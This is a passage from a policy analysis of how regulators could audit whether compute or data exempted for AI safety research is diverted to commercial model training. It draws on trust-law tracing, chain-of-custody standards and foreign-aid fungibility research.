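Let *G* be the unrestricted compute, *E* the exempted compute and *D* the compute spent on the deployed model. The unknown is *x*, the exempted part of *D*. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed *E* or *D*. The rest of the model's compute, *D* − *x*, came from the unrestricted pool and can't exceed *G*, so *x* must be at least *D* − *G*. Together, these limits give

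max(0, *D* − *G*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*E*, *D*)

With 80 unrestricted units and 20 exempted ones, the range depends on the size of the model:

| Compute spent on the model (*D*) | Smallest possible exempted part | Largest possible exempted part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |

At 60 units, the totals are equally consistent with a developer that used every exempted chip for safety research and one that used them all for its product. Totals alone prove diversion only when *D* exceeds *G*.

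The fictional developer is well short of that point. At 40% utilisation, its unrestricted chips deliver 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter, and its commercial run needs only 9 × 10^24. The exempted chips may have contributed between zero and 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or up to 69% of the run. Counting experiments and synthetic data as part of the model raises *D* to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the lower limit is still zero. At 35% utilisation, the unrestricted chips' output, *G*, would also be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether the lower limit was above zero would depend on measurement error.

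Records of other jobs can narrow the range. Suppose *D* is 60 and the auditor confirms that 30 unrestricted units went to serving customers. That leaves 50 unrestricted units for the model, so at least 10 exempted units went into it. If receipts also show that 8 exempted units were used for safety experiments, at most 12 went into the model. The auditor has narrowed the range from 0–20 to 10–12 without any record of the commercial run.

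### Picking a number inside the range

An allocation rule is a convention for assigning shares of a mixed pool to its uses. Three simple rules give three different answers:

| Allocation rule | Exempted part if *D* = 60 | Exempted part if *D* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares: *D* × *E* / (*G* + *E*) | 12 | 18 |
| Permitted use first: the model gets exempted compute only after the unrestricted pool runs out | 0 | 10 |
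| Worst case: the model gets as much exempted compute as possible | 20 | 20 |

None of these rules adds information about what the developer did. If *D* is 60, proportional shares give 12 whether the developer diverted none of the 20 units or all of them.

The choice of rule can still decide who is in breach. If exempted chips may not train commercial models at all, every developer that mixes its chips is in breach under proportional shares, even an honest one. Under "permitted use first", a developer is cleared if its unrestricted chips alone could have trained the model. The worst-case rule can also penalize honest developers, but it gives them a strong reason to keep the pools apart or keep better records. That makes it the best of the three for enforcing a ban, as long as the regulator announces it before the developer sets up its clusters.

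### Money in a mixed bank account

Courts have long had to divide mixed funds, typically after a trustee has paid other people's money into one account and spent part of it. Under the rule in Clayton's Case (1816), the first money paid into the account counts as the first withdrawn. Pawlowski (2026), in *A critique of the rule in Clayton's Case*, notes that judges and academics have criticised the rule.

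English and Hafeez-Baig compare it with two alternatives in *Tracing, Mixing, and Innocent Claimants*. In their example, a trustee pays £1,000 from trust A and then £1,000 from trust B into an empty account, and squanders £1,000. She then adds £1,000 from trust C, squanders another £200, and becomes insolvent with £1,800 left in the account.

| Rule | Trust A | Trust B | Trust C |
|---|---|---|---|
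| Clayton's Case (first in, first out) | £0 | £800 | £1,000 |
| Shares in proportion to deposits | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| Shares recalculated after every transaction | £450 | £450 | £900 |

The pounds in an account have no separate identities, so no bank statement could show which division is true. Courts choose between the rules on grounds of fairness and cost. English and Hafeez-Baig consider Clayton's Case arbitrary, since trusts A and B differ only in whose money arrived first. Judges developed the rule to settle accounts between banks and their customers, not to trace money. Australian courts reject it for mixed funds, while English courts keep it as a default that they readily set aside. Recalculating the shares each time is fairer to trust C, whose money arrived after most of the loss, but English courts have never done this, apparently because it is expensive and complicated.

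*Re Hallett's Estate* (1880) deals with a trustee who mixes trust money with his own. According to a model answer from Oxford University Press, courts presume that he spends his own money first. This protects the trust, because its money is then presumed to be still in the account.

For compute, the same presumption would protect the wrong party. A developer with 80 unrestricted and 20 exempted units that spent 60 on a product would count as having used only unrestricted ones. But used compute leaves no balance to reclaim, and the regulator is concerned with the model the developer made with it. *Tracing Cases*, a set of student notes from Digestible Notes, mentions the argument that, by the reasoning in *Hallett*, a successful investment might count as one the trustee made with the trust's money. That argument fits compute better. The successful investment here is the commercial model, so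 all 20 exempted units would count as used on it, which is the worst-case figure.

The lowest intermediate balance rule is more useful for compute because it draws on evidence about timing. A claimant can't trace more than the lowest balance the account reached after her money went in, unless someone later paid money in to replace what was lost. According to Digestible Notes, the owner of the mixed account in *Roscoe v Winder* ran it down to about £25. The account held £358 when he died, but the claimant could recover no more than £25 because the rest of the original money must have left the account.

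Compute needs an even stricter version because chip-hours left idle on Monday can't be used on Tuesday. An auditor should therefore calculate the range day by day. At 40% utilisation, the fictional developer's commercial run takes 33 days on the 8,000 unrestricted chips and 26 days on all 10,000. The quarterly totals can't show whether the run used exempted chips. But if it finished in 26 days, either the unrestricted chips reached 50% utilisation or the run also used exempted chips.

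### Certified goods

Companies that sell goods with a certified origin face the same problem when certified and ordinary materials go through one factory. *Chain of custody* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines five ways of handling it. This table lists them in the order of strength given by BSI (2020), the British standards body, and the last column gives a rough equivalent for exempted chips.

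| Model | What it requires | Equivalent for exempted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Goods stay traceable to a single origin | Records link each result to particular chips |
| Segregated | Certified goods stay apart from ordinary ones | Exempted chips form their own cluster |
| Controlled blending | Companies mix goods in known, uniform proportions | Every job runs on one fifth exempted chips |
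| Mass balance | Companies may mix goods if certified inputs and outputs match on average | A fifth of all work is safety research, on any chips |
| Book and claim | Certificates change hands separately from the goods | The developer pays another organisation for safety research and claims the credit |

The volume of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) on mass balance recommends the method for processes where the quantity of certified inputs is known but nobody can tell which outputs came from them. Another volume of *Chain of custody* (2026) illustrates book and claim with renewable electricity, which reaches customers through the same grid as other power. A buyer of certificates wants more renewable power on the grid and has no reason to care which power station supplies her.

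Some rules on compute have a similar aim. If a regulator wants 20 units of safety research done and the chips are identical, mass balance is enough, and the developer can keep its efficient pool. The auditor checks that the developer did 20 units of genuine safety research on any chips in the pool. Book and claim might even suit a promise like OpenAI's, if the promise were only to get the research done.

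The balancing period, over which inputs and outputs have to match, needs to be short. If it were a year, the fictional developer could put all 10,000 chips on its commercial model in January and make up the missing safety research in December. Its books would balance, but it would have finished the model a week sooner than it could have with only the unrestricted chips.

Mass balance doesn't suit a research-only dataset, because the licence forbids commercial use of particular texts. A developer that trains a commercial model on them can't make up for it by leaving out the same amount of other text. "Controlled mass balance", a stricter variant described in ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025), comes closer because even uncertified inputs must have specific attributes, such as compliance with a standard. For training data, the standard could be a licence that allows commercial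 use. The developer could then mix as many permitted sources as it liked, but would have to exclude the research-only dataset.

### Resources that survive being used

Neither the range nor the allocation rules work for data and know-how, because these can be copied, while compute, like money and cocoa, can be used only once. If the safety team trains a research model on all 1.5 billion tokens of the research-only collection, the same tokens are still available to the product team. Proving that the data was used for a permitted purpose therefore doesn't lower the maximum amount that could have gone into the commercial model.

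The lower limit fails too. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens but owned only 10 trillion tokens of unrestricted text. The other 5 trillion could be restricted text, or they could be unrestricted text used a second time.

Book-and-claim certificates don't solve this either. The owner of a certificate retires it when claiming the credit, which helps prevent two companies from claiming the same renewable power. An engineer's knowledge of how to filter web pages can't be retired this way, and each colleague she shares it with can use it as fully as she can.

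### When the resource never touches the model

Displacement can occur even if the developer keeps the exempted chips separate. Economists who study foreign aid call the same effect fungibility. In *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999) quote the World Bank economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who said in 1947 that when the Bank thinks it is financing a power station, "it is really financing a brothel". They explain the effect with the example of a donor who pays for a primary school. If the government would have built the school anyway, the aid in effect pays for whatever the government does with the money it saves.

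An auditor who visited the school would find a real building and genuine receipts, but these wouldn't show whether the school would have been built anyway. Perfect compute logs have the same weakness. Suppose two developers each have 80 unrestricted and 20 exempted units of compute. Both use all 20 exempted units for safety research and all 80 unrestricted units for commercial work. Without the exemption, one would have spent 15 of its 80 units on safety research and the other none. The exemption freed 15 units for commercial work at the first developer and none at the second, but their logs could be identical.

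In general,

displacement = safety research the developer would have done on unrestricted compute − safety research it did there

Logs contain only the amount being subtracted. No log contains the baseline it is subtracted from, because the baseline describes something that didn't happen.

Devarajan and colleagues also modelled why a recipient might not take advantage of this. A donor who notices may cut next year's aid, so treating earmarked money as ordinary income has a cost. Their model carries over to a developer that likes to spend a share *a* of its compute on safety research. The regulator wants the exempted compute to come on top of what the developer would have done anyway, which makes a total of *b* × *G*. For every unit by which the developer falls short, it suffers a penalty worth *p* units of compute. The best choice for the developer is then

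safety research = *a* × [*G* × (1 − *pb*) + *E*] / (1 − *p*)

This holds until *p* reaches (*b* − *a*)/*b*. Above that level, the developer does everything the regulator wants. Suppose that without an exemption the developer would spend a quarter of its 80 units, or 20 units, on safety research. The regulator exempts another 20 and wants a total of 40, so *b* is one half.

| Penalty per missing unit | Safety research on exempted compute | Safety research on unrestricted compute | Displacement |
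|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 or more | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The exempted chips run only safety research in every row, so inspecting them would reveal no difference between the rows. A strong enough penalty eliminates the displacement, but the regulator can impose it only if it knows the developer would have done 20 units of safety research anyway.

### How much earmarked aid displaces

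Estimates of how much foreign aid displaces governments' own spending vary widely. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, cite their group's finding that governments cut their own health spending by $0.46 for every dollar of health aid they received (95% confidence interval $0.24 to $0.67). Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, mention another study that found a cut of only $0.14 per dollar in low-income countries. They add that in some countries domestic health spending rose along with aid. They had earlier published a critique of the higher estimate but retracted it because of errors in their own statistics, which shows how hard this effect is to measure.

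The size of the effect seems to depend on whether the money passes through the government's budget. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through the public sector rose by 1% relative to the size of the economy, governments' own health spending was 0.026% lower the next year. At average spending levels, that is roughly 16 cents less per dollar of aid. The result disappeared in some versions of the analysis, such as when they measured spending per person. Federspiel and Borghi found no such reduction for aid that went through charities and companies, and suggest that a government can respond only to aid it can see. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) found that technical cooperation, used as a stand-in for aid outside the budget, also displaced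 little government spending on health and education.

A developer can always see its own exempted chips, so exempted compute is more like aid that goes through the recipient's budget. A regulator could reduce displacement by giving the compute to outside safety researchers, because the developer would know less about their plans and find it harder to cut its own work in response. But outsiders may lack access to the developer's models, which some safety research requires.

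An experiment in Malawi gives clearer evidence than these comparisons between countries. Jablonski, Seim and Ahlback (2020), in *An experiment on foreign aid and public spending changed our thinking*, asked 460 politicians to make real decisions about which schools in their areas would get education supplies. They told a random selection of the politicians about existing foreign aid projects at these schools. Those politicians were 22–29% less likely than the others to give anything to a school that had a project.

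A regulator would struggle to repeat this with AI developers. There are only a handful of leading ones, and their plans differ so much that the regulator would learn little about the rest from a random half.

Displacement also isn't always harmful. Jablonski and colleagues found no sign that politicians who learned of the aid favoured their supporters or relatives more than other politicians did. Many said they wanted to help schools that donors had overlooked. A developer might likewise use its freed chips to serve existing customers. If the general limit is meant to slow the training of more capable models, the regulator needs to worry only about freed chips that go to training or to research that supports it.

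### Agreeing on a baseline beforehand

The regulator and the developer could agree on a figure in advance, so that the regulator doesn't have to discover what the developer would have done. Some aid donors do something similar. Pacific Standard's *Letting Your Good Intentions Backfill My Budget* describes grants for which the donor sets out possible results beforehand and pays according to what the recipient achieves. A regulator could grant the 20 exempted units on condition that the developer also keeps 15 of its 80 unrestricted units on safety research. An auditor could then check both amounts against ordinary logs, although it would be as hard as before to decide what counts as safety research.

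This works well for enforcement because it replaces a question no one can answer with a spending floor. But a developer that meets the floor may still be displacing safety research. Suppose its unrestricted compute doubles to 160 units, of which it would otherwise have spent 30 on safety. A fixed floor of 15 units lets it move the other 15 to commercial work without breaking the rule. A floor of 18.75% of unrestricted compute would rise to 30 units and prevent this, but it would be too high if the developer had grown only to serve more customers.

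The developer can also influence the figure. If the regulator bases the floor on last year's safety research, a developer that expects this can cut that research from 15 units to 10 and face a lower floor every year afterwards. If the floor were based on a three-year average, the same cut would lower it by only 1.7 units.

Budgets and compute plans from before anyone proposed the exemption would be the best evidence for setting the floor. According to Murray and colleagues, a good estimate of aid displacement would need figures for every country and year on aid by sector and recipient, government spending by sector, and tax revenue. For a developer, the equivalent would be quarterly figures on its exempted compute, its own compute by purpose, and its total compute. A regulator that expects to grant exemptions should start collecting these figures well before it grants them.

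### Separate clusters and accounts

The most direct way to prevent mixing is to put the exempted chips in their own cluster and keep them out of jobs that run outside it. No exempted compute can then enter a commercial run on the other chips. A traffic limit like the one in Lucid Computing's design could enforce this separation. Scher and Thiergart also consider that approach promising. If the limit were placed around all 2,000 exempted chips instead of around small groups of them, the safety team could still train models inside the cluster, but an auditor would have to check that nobody trained a commercial model there.

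The main drawback of giving the safety team its own cluster is idle time. If the team had enough work to fill only 75% of the quarter's hours, 1.08 million chip-hours would go unused. At $3 an hour, that is $3.2 million, or 5% of the developer's whole compute bill. Large experiments would also run more slowly. One that takes a day on all 10,000 chips would take five days on the safety team's cluster, and some large models might not fit on it at all. Lending idle chips to the product team would avoid the waste but bring back the mixing.

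Giving each pool its own account, budget and project code costs very little and doesn't keep any safety work out of products. But separate accounts alone are only reliable if the labels are honest.

Data and know-how are harder to keep separate than chips. A folder that the product team's accounts can't open is easy to set up and works well until somebody copies the data. To separate know-how, a developer would have to keep safety researchers away from product teams, perhaps for six months after they change jobs. This would exclude the people who know most about making its products safe.

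### A gate on what leaves the cluster

Results can still move between separate clusters, so a developer also needs an output gate that checks everything leaving the exempted cluster. The gate could block all model weights, let test scores through, and send datasets, code and written findings to a reviewer. Scher and Thiergart discuss strong security for keeping weights inside a data centre, but no gate can stop researchers from sharing findings they remember.

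A strict gate would also block results that make products safer. The fictional safety team's tool for detecting cheating took 30% of the team's hours, or about $750,000 in staff costs. If the tool couldn't leave the cluster, the product team would have to pay for a second version or train the commercial model without such a tool. If a rule like this had applied in 2017, OpenAI might have had to develop learning from human feedback twice before using it in ChatGPT.

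A gate could instead let through anything the safety team has published. The developer would gain no exclusive advantage from its exemption, and other companies could make their products safer too. But they could use any finding that makes training cheaper, so the exemption might speed up the whole industry. Some safety findings, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards, are also too dangerous to publish.

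### Spending floors and release reviews

A spending floor is the only one of these remedies that limits displacement. It wastes little compute, because the developer can run the safety research on any available chips, and it lets the results reach products. But the quality of the research can suffer. A developer three units short in the last week of the quarter may repeat old experiments on larger models or relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. A regulator that also wants to keep exempted work out of commercial models needs to combine the floor with segregation.

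In a release review, the developer lists the exempted findings, data and models that contributed to a product, and a reviewer decides which are acceptable before customers get the product. The reviewer could approve the tool that detects cheating and refuse a technique that only makes training cheaper. This would let more safety work into products than a strict gate would. But the list would leave out any contribution that the developer hadn't recorded and its employees had forgotten.

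If the reviewer refuses a technique after training has finished, the developer may have to repeat the whole commercial run, costing about $19 million. Reviewing the plan before the run starts would avoid most of that risk and would also cover models that the developer never intends to release.
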